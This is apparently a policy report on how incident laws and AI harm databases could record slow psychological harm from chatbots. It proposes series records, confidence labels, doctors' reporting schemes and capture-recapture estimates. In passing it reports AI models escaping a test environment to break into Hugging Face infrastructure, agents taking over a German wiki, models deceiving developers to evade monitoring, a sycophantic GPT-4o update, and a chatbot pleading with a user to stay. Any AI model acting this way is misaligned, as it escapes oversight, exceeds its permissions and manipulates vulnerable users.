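| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights obligations | 15 days |

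A reasonable suspicion that the model was involved is enough to require a report. The Code's entry on health covers "serious harm to a person's health (mental and/or physical)", without requiring a disease. The company must update its report at least every four weeks and send a final version within 60 days of resolving the incident.

Several other provisions suit slow harm. A report gives start and end dates, which can be approximate, and names "the victim or affected group". A company can combine similar serious incidents in one report if they occur within the reporting period. The Code also lists public mental health among the risks companies should consider when assessing a model. Companies must look for incidents in outside sources, including media reports, research papers and incident databases, and give users a way to report them, as the Future of Life Institute (2025) summarises. A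 company that relied on the press and the databases would miss much of the slow harm that those sources miss.

*Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by the law firm act legal, explains that the Commission wants companies to keep records before anything goes wrong because information about what led to an incident is often scattered and easily lost by the time the company hears of it. The Code makes companies keep incident records for at least five years. That is long enough for most harm from chatbots, but would have been too short for asbestos, because the diseases it causes usually appear decades after exposure.

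The publicly known reports concern security and control. In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI told the AI Office about the incident. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) argues that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. In September the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had also filed a report about AI agents that took over a dormant German wiki.

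Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, doubts that the wiki episode met the definition, since nobody died and no infrastructure failed. He thinks the Code made it easier for OpenAI to report, because its signatories agree that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) does not mention any question about users' mental health, though members of the Act's advisory forum discussed AI companions that month as a possible topic for future work. It is not public whether any company has reported a user's suicide.

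### California and New York

California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires developers of the most advanced models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Sidhu and colleagues set out the four kinds of event that count:

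- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

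California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. New York's RAISE Act originally set a similar threshold of 100 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage, but the final version uses California's definition of a critical safety incident.

The fourth kind of event requires no injury, so these laws can produce a warning about a deceptive model before it has harmed anyone. They would not produce a report about an ill user, because the legislators were trying to prevent catastrophes. A state that relied only on these reports would not learn about ordinary injuries.

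Some states have separate laws on companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or emotional support. California's SB 243, also from 2025, requires operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. From July 2027, operators must also tell the state's Office of Suicide Prevention each year how many times they referred users to a crisis service. New York's companion law, as enacted, requires a similar procedure but no report.

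California's count of crisis referrals will be the first official figure of its kind, and it will be easy to misread. Suppose two companies each have 1,000 users a year who tell a chatbot that they want to die. One company's chatbot recognises 900 of them and refers them to a crisis line, while the other's recognises and refers only 300. The more careful company would report three times as many referrals. Neither company has to report what happened to the users afterwards.

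### Three cases under each law

The following three cases are invented. A 19-year-old student talks to a companion chatbot every night for seven months and then dies by suicide. A thousand users of another chatbot become more dependent on it over a year. They sleep badly and see less of their friends, and 30 of them become too ill to work. In a warehouse, software times a worker's every movement and warns her whenever she falls behind. After eight months her doctor diagnoses depression and signs her off work.

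The table assumes that the student, the users and the worker live where each law applies, and that the EU's high-risk rules have taken effect.

| | Student's suicide | Thousand dependent users | Monitored worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 73 | System not covered | System not covered | Covered if the software is new, but it may not have malfunctioned |
| EU, Code of Practice | Reportable if the company makes a covered model and finds out | Perhaps reportable for the 30 | Software probably not built on a covered model |
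| SB 53 and RAISE | Not a critical safety incident | Not a critical safety incident | Not a critical safety incident |
| California's SB 243 | Counted only if the chatbot referred the student to a crisis service | Counted only for such referrals | Not a companion chatbot |

The European Commission's *AI Act* describes high-risk uses including recruitment, exam scoring, credit and critical infrastructure, but not companion chatbots. A chatbot that recognised emotions from a user's voice might qualify, because emotion recognition is listed. Otherwise, only the Code would cover the student's death, and it applies only to the most capable models. A small company running its chatbot on a weaker model would not have to report the death.

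Even a company with a covered model may not learn of the student's death, because all it sees is that the account is no longer active. The parents may not know about the conversations, just as Sophie Rottenberg's parents did not know about hers while she was alive. If they found the chat logs two years later and sued, the company would have ten days from learning of its model's involvement to report the death, and the AI Office would hear of it two years late. Under SB 53, the company would not have to report the death even if it knew about the model's involvement, because nobody stole the model, the model did not escape control, and one death does not meet the law's definition of a catastrophe.

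The thousand users are a difficult case because the Code refers to "a person's health". The 30 who are too ill to work may each have suffered serious harm, and the company could cover several of them in one report. The other 970 have each suffered milder harm, and the Code has no rule for adding mild harms together into a serious one. The company could see in its logs that these people were talking to the chatbot until four in the morning, but not that any of them had stopped working. If its statistics showed a rise in dependence, it is unclear whether the company would be "aware" of 30 serious incidents it could not identify.

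To count as a "widespread infringement" under the Act, the conduct in this case must break EU law and, under the draft guidance, qualify as a serious incident in a high-risk system. Harm to public health is not enough on its own, although the draft includes public health among people's collective interests.

The worker has the strongest case for a report, because managing workers is a high-risk use and a doctor has diagnosed her with depression that stops her working. If the software had set her targets too high by mistake, that would be a malfunction, and the provider would probably have to report her illness. If it measured her accurately and her employer chose the targets, the software worked as intended, even though her depression is just as serious.

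The provider would also have to hear about it. An employer that identifies a serious incident must tell the provider, within 24 hours under the draft. But the employer may have only a sick note that reads "work-related stress" and does not mention the software. In Britain, her illness would also be missing from employers' disease reports.

### Why legislators chose narrow triggers

The Commission explains in the draft guidance that without a focus on serious incidents, authorities would receive a flow of reports that require no action. Article 73 requires an authority to take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving a report, so each one costs public money. Britain shortened its own list of reportable diseases in 2013 for a similar reason.

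The concern is reasonable for chatbots. More than a million ChatGPT users a week show signs of suicidal planning. If OpenAI had to file a report on each of them, no regulator could read them all, and the few reports about people the chatbot had harmed would be very hard to find.

This argument justifies a high threshold for severity, and the EU's threshold is already high. It is a much weaker argument for requiring a malfunction, which would exclude the warehouse worker however ill she became, or for leaving companion chatbots out of Article 73. There are surely far fewer suicides in which a company has reason to suspect its chatbot than there are distressed users. The argument also doesn't apply to yearly totals such as California's count of crisis referrals, which regulators can read in an afternoon, whatever its faults.

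The Code already has a second, lower level of record-keeping for near misses, which it defines as situations in which a serious incident could have happened but did not. Hennis points out that the Act never uses the term. Companies draw on information about near misses when they reassess a model's risks. The final report on a serious incident must include any connected patterns the company has detected, which may include totals of near misses. If no serious incident triggers a report, these reporting rules don't require the company to send those totals to anyone.

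## How an AI harm taxonomy can record diffuse and psychological harm

The editors of an AI incident database write their own case definition and harm taxonomy, so they can change how they record slow harm without waiting for a new law. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) calls psychological harm from chatbots and gradual manipulation "standing conditions", meaning mild harm that continues across a large population with no clear beginning or end. This harm is not a hazard in the OECD's sense, because it is already happening.

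Six changes would let a database record ongoing conditions as well as events such as car crashes and false arrests. Each has a precedent in a compensation scheme, a doctors' reporting network or a recent AI template, but also a drawback.

### A lower standard of proof

The editor of an AI incident database needs much less evidence to record a harm than a benefits office needs to approve a claim. Similarly, American employers log injuries without admitting fault. Drug regulators also accept weak evidence at first. Britain set up its Yellow Card scheme for drug side effects in 1964, after the thalidomide disaster, and anyone who suspects that a medicine caused a reaction can now report it. A report prompts regulators to look for similar cases, and they decide later whether the drug was responsible.

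The drawback is that some entries will be wrong. Someone who downloads 500 chatbot cases may not notice that half of them rest only on a relative's suspicion, so each record needs a label showing how sure the editors are about the cause. According to Sidhu and colleagues, annotators for one taxonomy of technical failures in the AIID already mark each cause as "known" or "potential". For illness, a longer scale would be more useful, like the World Health Organization's scale for suspected drug reactions, which runs from "certain" through "probable" and "possible" to "unlikely".

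A likely problem is that editors will mark everything "possible". Drug assessors avoid this partly by checking whether the reaction stopped when the patient stopped taking the drug, and whether it came back when the patient started again. Editors could ask chatbot users the same questions. If a user sleeps better after quitting and worse again after going back, that is fairly good evidence that the chatbot is affecting their sleep, much as a baker's asthma improving on holiday is evidence that the bakery is causing it.

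### A record for a series or a continuing exposure

The AI Incident Database (AIID) has a partial precedent for recording diffuse harm, which it calls a "variant". *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025) defines a variant as an event that shares the causes, harms and system characteristics of an incident already in the database. This suits a second wrongful arrest involving the same facial recognition tool, but it suits chatbot dependence less well, because there may be several hundred people who are each somewhat worse off and no original incident to link them to.

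The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has a useful rule that financial firms must add together related computer failures that share a root cause. Gomez and colleagues included this rule in eight criteria for deciding whether an AI incident needs an international response, and tried the criteria on ten incidents. In the case about psychological harm from chatbots, no single conversation was serious enough to qualify, but the conversations did qualify when assessed as a group.

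A series record would cover one product (or one kind of product), one pattern of harm and a stated period. It would give the number of people known to have been harmed and, if published, the number of users. Editors would link individual cases to it. They could also open a series on the basis of a sound study, even if it identified no one who was harmed. The record of actual harm would then include the women whom recruiting software ranks slightly too low.

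Recording harm as series makes counting harder, because one series may cover 20 people and another 20,000. Editors would have to publish the number of series separately from the number of people they are known to cover, and avoid adding series and single incidents into one total.

A series could also stay open forever without being useful to anyone. Gomez and colleagues point out that a permanent harm either sets off an alarm all the time or never does. They recommend the approach banks take to fraud, which is to expect some losses and act when losses exceed a set tolerance. A database would apply this by updating each series once a year by the same method and flagging unusual changes in its rate or severity. If reports stop, editors should mark the series as dormant rather than closed, since some harms appear late.

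### Several harm codes, with the path as well as the outcome

Two recent templates for reporting AI incidents let a reporter choose more than one type of harm. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) presents the OECD's template. Perset and colleagues collected 88 possible fields from four existing systems, including the AIID and the OECD's own monitor, kept ten that appeared in at least three of them, and added 19 others. Seven of the 29 fields are mandatory. *AI Incidents* (Dixon and Frase, 2025) presents CSET's template, which is intended mainly for compulsory reports by companies. Both templates list the same seven types of harm, including psychological harm, which CSET's 2023 taxonomy for the AIID had left out.

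If a taxonomy allows several harm codes per incident, the death of the 14-year-old Character.AI user would count as both physical and psychological harm. A record also needs to show how the harm came about. CSET's template has a separate field for the mechanism of harm, and the OECD's lists six kinds of link between an AI system and an incident.

The OECD's categories for linking AI systems to harm do not suit chatbot dependence very well. An AI system is a "direct cause" only if it malfunctions or gives a wrong output. "Overreliance" is grouped with intentional misuse, and the example is a doctor who accepts a wrong treatment suggested by a diagnostic tool. A companion chatbot that keeps a lonely person up all night by working as designed would have to go under "contributing factor" or "other". The EU's draft guidance has a similar problem because it requires a malfunction.

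The path to a harm can have several steps. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) treats an incident as the result of a chain of causes, from how developers built the system to the setting in which people use it. One of its examples is the April 2025 update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o model overly flattering. OpenAI suspected that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, had combined to cause this. If a user became deluded that month, the path might run from the update to a chatbot that agreed with everything, then to lost sleep, then to psychosis. If editors coded each step, a researcher could find every case that involved lost sleep, whether the harm was temporary or fatal.

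Each extra code gives coders another chance to disagree, and they may start to apply every code. Editors could limit both problems by choosing one main outcome for each incident and requiring a passage in the source to support each additional code.

A taxonomy also needs severity levels that fit diffuse and psychological harm. In the test by Gomez and colleagues, both psychological harm from chatbots and a wave of sexual deepfakes reached level 3 out of 5 in several categories but level 4 in none. The level descriptions did not fit distress or emotional dependence, and the criteria had no way to combine scores across categories. A scale for psychological harm could describe what the person can no longer do, such as sleep, see friends, or work. The European Commission's draft test for a serious disease works roughly this way.

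### Separate dates for exposure, onset and report

The OECD's template has one optional field for the date of the incident, the "date of first known occurrence". CSET's has a start date, an end date and a duration. Neither has separate fields for the day a person first used a system and the day they became ill.

The date of first use matters for chatbot harm for the same reason the date of first exposure did for mesothelioma. Chatbot harm develops faster than mesothelioma, but the products also change faster. Suppose a woman starts using a companion chatbot in March 2025, stops sleeping in November and reports it in June 2027. A count by year of report puts her in 2027, by which time the company may have replaced the model twice. The date of first use, with the dates of later updates, would show which versions she used.

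Recording onset and report dates separately also lets editors estimate how many reports are still to come. If half of past reports arrived within a year of onset, and a database has 60 reports one year after a group of people fell ill, the eventual total should be about 120. The estimate holds only if people keep reporting at the same pace, which a well-publicised lawsuit could easily change.

Many people will not remember exact dates, so editors should accept a month or a year and note whether it comes from a chat log, a doctor or memory. A missing date is better left blank than filled with the date of the report, which would make a slow harm look sudden.

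### An open category and a rule for leaving it

A harm taxonomy needs an equivalent of the open item on a compensation list. For example, *The Health and Occupation Research Network* (van Tongeren, 2025) describes how researchers sort the causes of work-related stress that British doctors report into six categories, such as excessive demands, poor relationships and badly managed change. About 20% of the reported cases fit none of them. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), which covers failures by AI agents, applies the same principle. Its editors give each record one or more causes from a standard security list and mark the records to which the list does not apply.

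An open category needs a free-text field, because a form can't list harms that nobody has noticed yet. Frase and Dixon's *AI Incident Collection* recommends gathering both structured and unstructured data on AI incidents. The reports that American banks file on suspicious transactions combine both. Free text takes longer to analyse, although a language model can now do much of the initial sorting.

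Editors could end up using the open category for any difficult case. Sidhu and colleagues warn that most incidents would now fall under "other" in a technology-based taxonomy written before the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots.

A written rule for promoting a pattern to a named category would reduce this risk. For example, editors could promote a pattern when 15 records from at least three unconnected sources describe it within two years, and when two coders working separately can identify it with a Krippendorff's alpha of at least 0.67. Three records could be enough if each describes a death. Any such thresholds are arbitrary, but editors would publish them before knowing which harms would meet them. Requiring unconnected sources would stop one newspaper campaign or one law firm from creating a category. Harms that reporters prefer to cover would probably still be promoted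 first.

### A standing panel

The AIID's editors can decide whether a record belongs in a category, but not whether chatbots in general cause depression. A panel of clinicians, epidemiologists, engineers and people who have been harmed could grade the evidence for each category and publish the results. Britain's Industrial Injuries Advisory Council has done similar work since the 1940s, and the EU's list of suspected occupational diseases shows that a public body can acknowledge a possible link while it continues to collect cases.

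Mengesha and colleagues offer a starting point for the grades. They rank direct measurement highest, then estimates from several partial sources, then expert judgement. If the plausible range is more than a hundredfold, or the experts cannot agree, they give no estimate and treat that as a finding. At the end of 2026, a panel would probably grade the evidence on chatbots and psychosis as case reports and small series of patients, with no reliable rate.

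The panel would also recode old records whenever it added or changed a category. A language model could do most of the recoding, as MIT's does now, while people checked a sample. Without somebody responsible for revising it, a taxonomy could stay unchanged for decades, as some Australian states' compensation lists did.

The panel's members would need to be paid, and the organisations with the most money and data are the companies whose products it would assess. The panel could also make its grades a requirement for entry to the database, which would then need the same proof as a compensation scheme. The panel's rules should therefore prevent it from deleting a record just because the evidence for that category of harm is weak.

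### Collecting reports from doctors and users

These changes will achieve little if the editors never receive reports of slow harm. British researchers faced the same problem with occupational disease, and in 1989 they began asking doctors to report cases. The University of Manchester now runs their scheme, the Health and Occupation Research network (THOR), which holds about 130,000 cases.

HSE's *Work-related ill health statistics based on reports by specialist physicians to THOR* explains the method. Doctors volunteer to report new cases that they think work caused or made worse, giving the diagnosis, the job and the suspected cause, but nothing that identifies the patient. Some report every month. The rest report for one randomly chosen month a year, and statisticians multiply their cases by 12. In 2024, 140 occupational physicians reported 96 cases, which gave an estimate of 789 for the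 year. These figures are consistent with 33 cases from the monthly reporters and 63 from the others (33 + 12 × 63 = 789).

Doctors apply the same "more likely than not" standard as the Industrial Injuries Advisory Council. But they rely on judgement and ordinary clinical tests, and their decision doesn't lead to a payment, so it takes far less work than a benefits claim.

The network has been useful for spotting hazards. Van Tongeren quotes a 1981 paper which argued that routine statistics had never led to the discovery of a new occupational disease, and that finding hazards usually depended on "astute clinical observation". Chest doctors in the network reported an average of 9.3 cases of silicosis a year from 1996 to 2017 and 16.3 a year from 2018 to 2024. The patients' average age fell from 61 to about 56, and some were under 35. Many of the recent cases were in people who cut kitchen worktops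 from engineered stone, which can be more than 90% silica. Part of the increase reflects better detection, because doctors encouraged patients' colleagues to get examined.

Psychiatrists could each report chatbot cases in the same way, for one month a year. A monthly card would prompt them to ask about chatbots, whereas the Vanderbilt and Danish researchers could only search what clinicians had happened to write down. Britain had a psychiatrists' scheme for work-related mental illness from 1999 to 2009, but none of the four schemes listed in the University of Manchester's *THOR-UK reporting schemes* is specifically for psychiatrists. The university's contract to run the network until June 2028 already covers emerging risks, according to its *New contract*.

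The network's reliance on volunteers is a weakness. Its 108 participating family doctors reported only six cases in 2024, far too few to show a trend. Doctors also tire of reporting, and return blank cards more often the longer they take part. When researchers allowed for this, the estimated fall in work-related skin disease changed from 3.8% to 3.4% a year. The small change from postcards to an online form had a more visible effect. Reports from skin doctors dropped when the network made the switch in 2011 and recovered when it brought the postcards back in 2012.

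### Comparing reports about different products

Drug regulators can use side-effect reports even when they don't know how many people take a drug. Suppose 1% of the reports about all other drugs mention tendon pain, but 20 of the 200 reports about a new drug (10%) do. That share is ten times as high, so regulators would investigate, though they could not yet say how often the drug damages tendons.

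Editors could do the same for chatbots. If 12% of complaints about one companion chatbot mentioned lost sleep, compared with 3% of complaints about the others, the difference would need explaining. It could come from the product, its users, or a television report about that chatbot and insomnia, so editors should check whether the complaints arrived before or after any such report.

What gets recorded also depends on who has to report. In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, Gailmard, Spence and colleagues drew on reporting systems in health care and other industries. They recommend compulsory reports only for narrowly defined, severe events, and voluntary reports for milder harm. They warn that a broad duty can discourage reporting or fill the system with poor data. Under their approach, a company would have to report a death, while a user or doctor could choose to report dependence. Dixon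 and Frase suggest a shorter form on which members of the public would describe what happened, the system and the circumstances.

Dixon and Frase would exclude issues and systemic risks from mandatory reporting because they fear the volume of reports would overwhelm the system. A series record that editors update once a year would not add to that volume.

### Estimating the cases nobody recorded

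Even with better collection, some cases will be missing from every source. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking a catch, releasing it and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Epidemiologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to estimate how many patients are missing from all their lists.

Suppose doctors have reported 40 cases of chatbot-related illness in a city, a survey of families has found 50, and 20 cases are on both lists. Altogether, 70 different people are known. The doctors found 20 of the survey's 50 cases, or 40%. If they found 40% of all cases too, their 40 reports imply a total of 100. In general, the estimate is the size of one list multiplied by the size of the other, divided by the overlap:

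40 × 50 ÷ 20 = 100

About 30 people are therefore missing from both lists. The calculation assumes that cases on one list are no more likely than the rest to be on the other, that every case has some chance of appearing on each list, and that researchers can recognise the same person on both.

Two databases that rely on the same news don't meet the first two conditions. Suppose there are 1,000 cases in a country and newspapers report 100 of them, 40 in stories that run for weeks and 60 in one short item each. One database includes 32 of the heavily covered cases and 8 of the briefly covered ones, and the other includes 35 and 15. Even if the editors work separately, about 28 heavily covered cases and 2 briefly covered ones will be in both. The databases again have 40 and 50 cases, but the overlap is 30, and the estimate falls to 67.

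| Sources | Cases in the first | Cases in the second | In both | Estimate | True total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors and a survey, independent of each other | 40 | 50 | 20 | 100 | 100 |
| Two databases fed by the same news | 40 | 50 | 30 | 67 | 1,000 |
| Sources that tend to find different people | 40 | 50 | 5 | 400 | 100 |

The estimate of 67 is lower than the 100 cases reported in newspapers because famous cases tend to be in both databases. It also leaves out the other 900 cases, which had no chance of being in either database because no journalist reported them. If the overlap were only 20, the estimate would rise to 100, which matches the number of cases in the news but is still a tenth of the true total. The estimate can also be much too high if the two sources cover different groups. For example, if one finds mostly teenagers whose parents sue and the other mostly adults in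 hospital, the overlap will be small and will inflate the estimate.

*The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (2026) describes this problem in an aviation database. The project had planned to compare its collection with two worldwide lists of accidents and estimate how many events all three had missed. It dropped the plan because it had already copied both lists into its collection, so the overlap would only have shown that its software had read the same files. The paper concludes that modelling the dependence between the sources would not fix this.

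With several lists, researchers can sometimes account for connections between them. *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (2026) applies this approach to fatal incidents at sea. It records which reporting systems contain each known incident, groups the incidents, and estimates how many are missing from each group. No model can detect incidents that had no chance of appearing on any list.

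The AIID and the OECD monitor both collect news reports, and each had only a handful of individual cases of chatbot-related suicide or self-harm for 2025. An estimate from such small and similar sources would be useless. A doctors' reporting scheme and an anonymous survey would be a much better pair, but someone would need to match the people across the two.

### One complaint, recorded twice

Mr Hale, a 41-year-old bookkeeper, is an invented example. In January 2026, after a divorce, he starts talking to a companion chatbot. By May he is talking to it until 3 a.m. most nights and has stopped seeing friends. The chatbot is always polite, but when he tries to log off it tells him how much it will miss him. In August his doctor diagnoses depression and signs him off work for six weeks. He had one earlier episode of depression, at 29. In October he gives up the chatbot for two weeks and sleeps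 better, but when he goes back to it his sleep worsens again. In December he sends in a complaint with his chat log and his sick note. The table shows how editors might record his case in the OECD's 2025 template and in a revised record with the changes described above.

| | OECD template | Revised record |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Psychological and economic | Depression (main outcome), lost sleep, isolation, lost earnings |
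| Severity | "Incident" or "serious incident" | Unable to work for six weeks |
| Link to the AI system | "Contributing factor", or "overreliance" | Emotional appeals to stay, then nightly use, lost sleep and isolation, then depression |
| Dates | One optional date, which could be January, May or August | First use January, onset May, diagnosis August, report December |
| Confidence about the cause | No field | Lost sleep "probable", depression "possible" |
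| Other possible causes | Only in the free text | Divorce, earlier depression |
| Effect of stopping | Only in the free text | Better after two weeks, worse on return |
| Similar cases | No field | Linked to a series on the same product |

The OECD's template suits Mr Hale's case better than the previous sections might suggest. He can submit it himself as a user and select psychological harm, and the OECD's definition of an incident includes circumstances as well as events. The description in his record would contain most of the story.

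With 500 such records, a researcher could use the OECD fields to count how many people reported psychological harm. The researcher could learn when the harm began, whether people got better when they stopped using the system, and how many had been depressed before only by reading all 500 descriptions, and only if every reporter had included these details.

The revised record gives his sleep loss and his depression different confidence labels because his sleep improved and worsened as his use of the chatbot changed, while his depression could easily have come from the divorce. If the database already has 22 similar complaints about the product, 18 of which mention lost sleep, adding his would make a series of 23 people, 19 of them with lost sleep. The yearly totals would count this as one series and 23 people, even if no newspaper had written about any of them.

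### False positives

Some of those 23 people would have become ill anyway. Suppose a database contains 20 cases marked "probable", 18 of which really involved a chatbot, and 100 marked "possible", 60 of which did. Deleting every "possible" case would remove 40 mistakes but also lose 60 real cases. If the editors keep them, a cautious reader can still choose to use only the 20 "probable" cases, and a researcher looking for patterns can usually tolerate the 40 mistakes.

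Mistakes do more damage when concentrated on one product. A company in the news will attract more doubtful complaints than an obscure competitor, and a rival could submit false ones. Editors can check chat logs, publish the company's reply in the record, and avoid ranking products by the number of reports. These steps would not fully protect a small company from a wave of mistaken complaints, which is the strongest reason to keep the confidence labels next to the totals.

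### Labels that spread distress

Warnings about keyboards may have made the Australian RSI epidemic worse. A category called "AI psychosis" or "chatbot addiction" might similarly lead a worried person to interpret a bad week as an illness. A database entry reaches far fewer people than a newspaper campaign, so the direct risk is probably small, but newspapers could report on a newly named category and bring it to a wider audience.

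Editors can give patterns plainer names than the popular terms. "Lost sleep with prolonged chatbot use", for example, describes a pattern without suggesting a disease or settling the cause. Fewer people will search for a name like that, so the record should also include the popular terms as keywords. Before editors make a pattern a named category, a public body could start a repeated anonymous survey, which would help explain any later rise in reports.

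Deciding not to name the harm also has a drawback, because Mr Hale's doctor is unlikely to ask about chatbots if nobody has told doctors what to look for.

### Privacy

A chat log may contain a person's sexual history, suicidal thoughts and comments about relatives who never agreed to appear in a database. Even with names removed, the details of a person's life can identify them. The doctors' network avoids much of the problem by never collecting names, and HSE usually combines categories when fewer than five cases might reveal a patient. Jiao and colleagues published their codes and methods for the child-related incidents in a form that minimizes private information.

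The safest approach for a database would be to publish the codes, approximate dates and a short summary, and to keep the log private or let the user keep it. Outsiders could then no longer check the record against its source, and the ability to do so is one of the AIID's main strengths. Dixon and Frase recommend an independent investigation agency for serious incidents. Such an agency could check a sample of private logs on the public's behalf. It could also match people across sources for capture-recapture, which a database without names cannot do.

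### Comparability over time

When a database adds a new category of harm, its counts from before and after the change are not directly comparable. Suppose it has 80 cases of psychological harm in 2027 under its old rules and 130 in 2028 under new ones. The new rules alone could account for the increase. If the editors also code the 2027 cases under the new rules and get 120, the comparable increase is from 120 to 130, or about 8%.

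When official classifications of jobs and industries change, the doctors' network codes its data under both the old and new systems for a period. An AI incident database could do the same, and also keep every old version of its codes so that researchers could reproduce earlier results. It could fix the seven broad types of harm for many years and change only the detailed categories beneath them.

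Mengesha and colleagues note that a steady bias does little damage to a trend as long as the measurement method stays the same. Editors who start asking doctors for cases will change the method, and recoding cannot produce the reports that doctors would have sent in earlier years, so they should publish the news cases and the doctors' cases separately. Recoding also cannot recover a date of first use that nobody recorded, so adding the extra dates is the most urgent of these changes.
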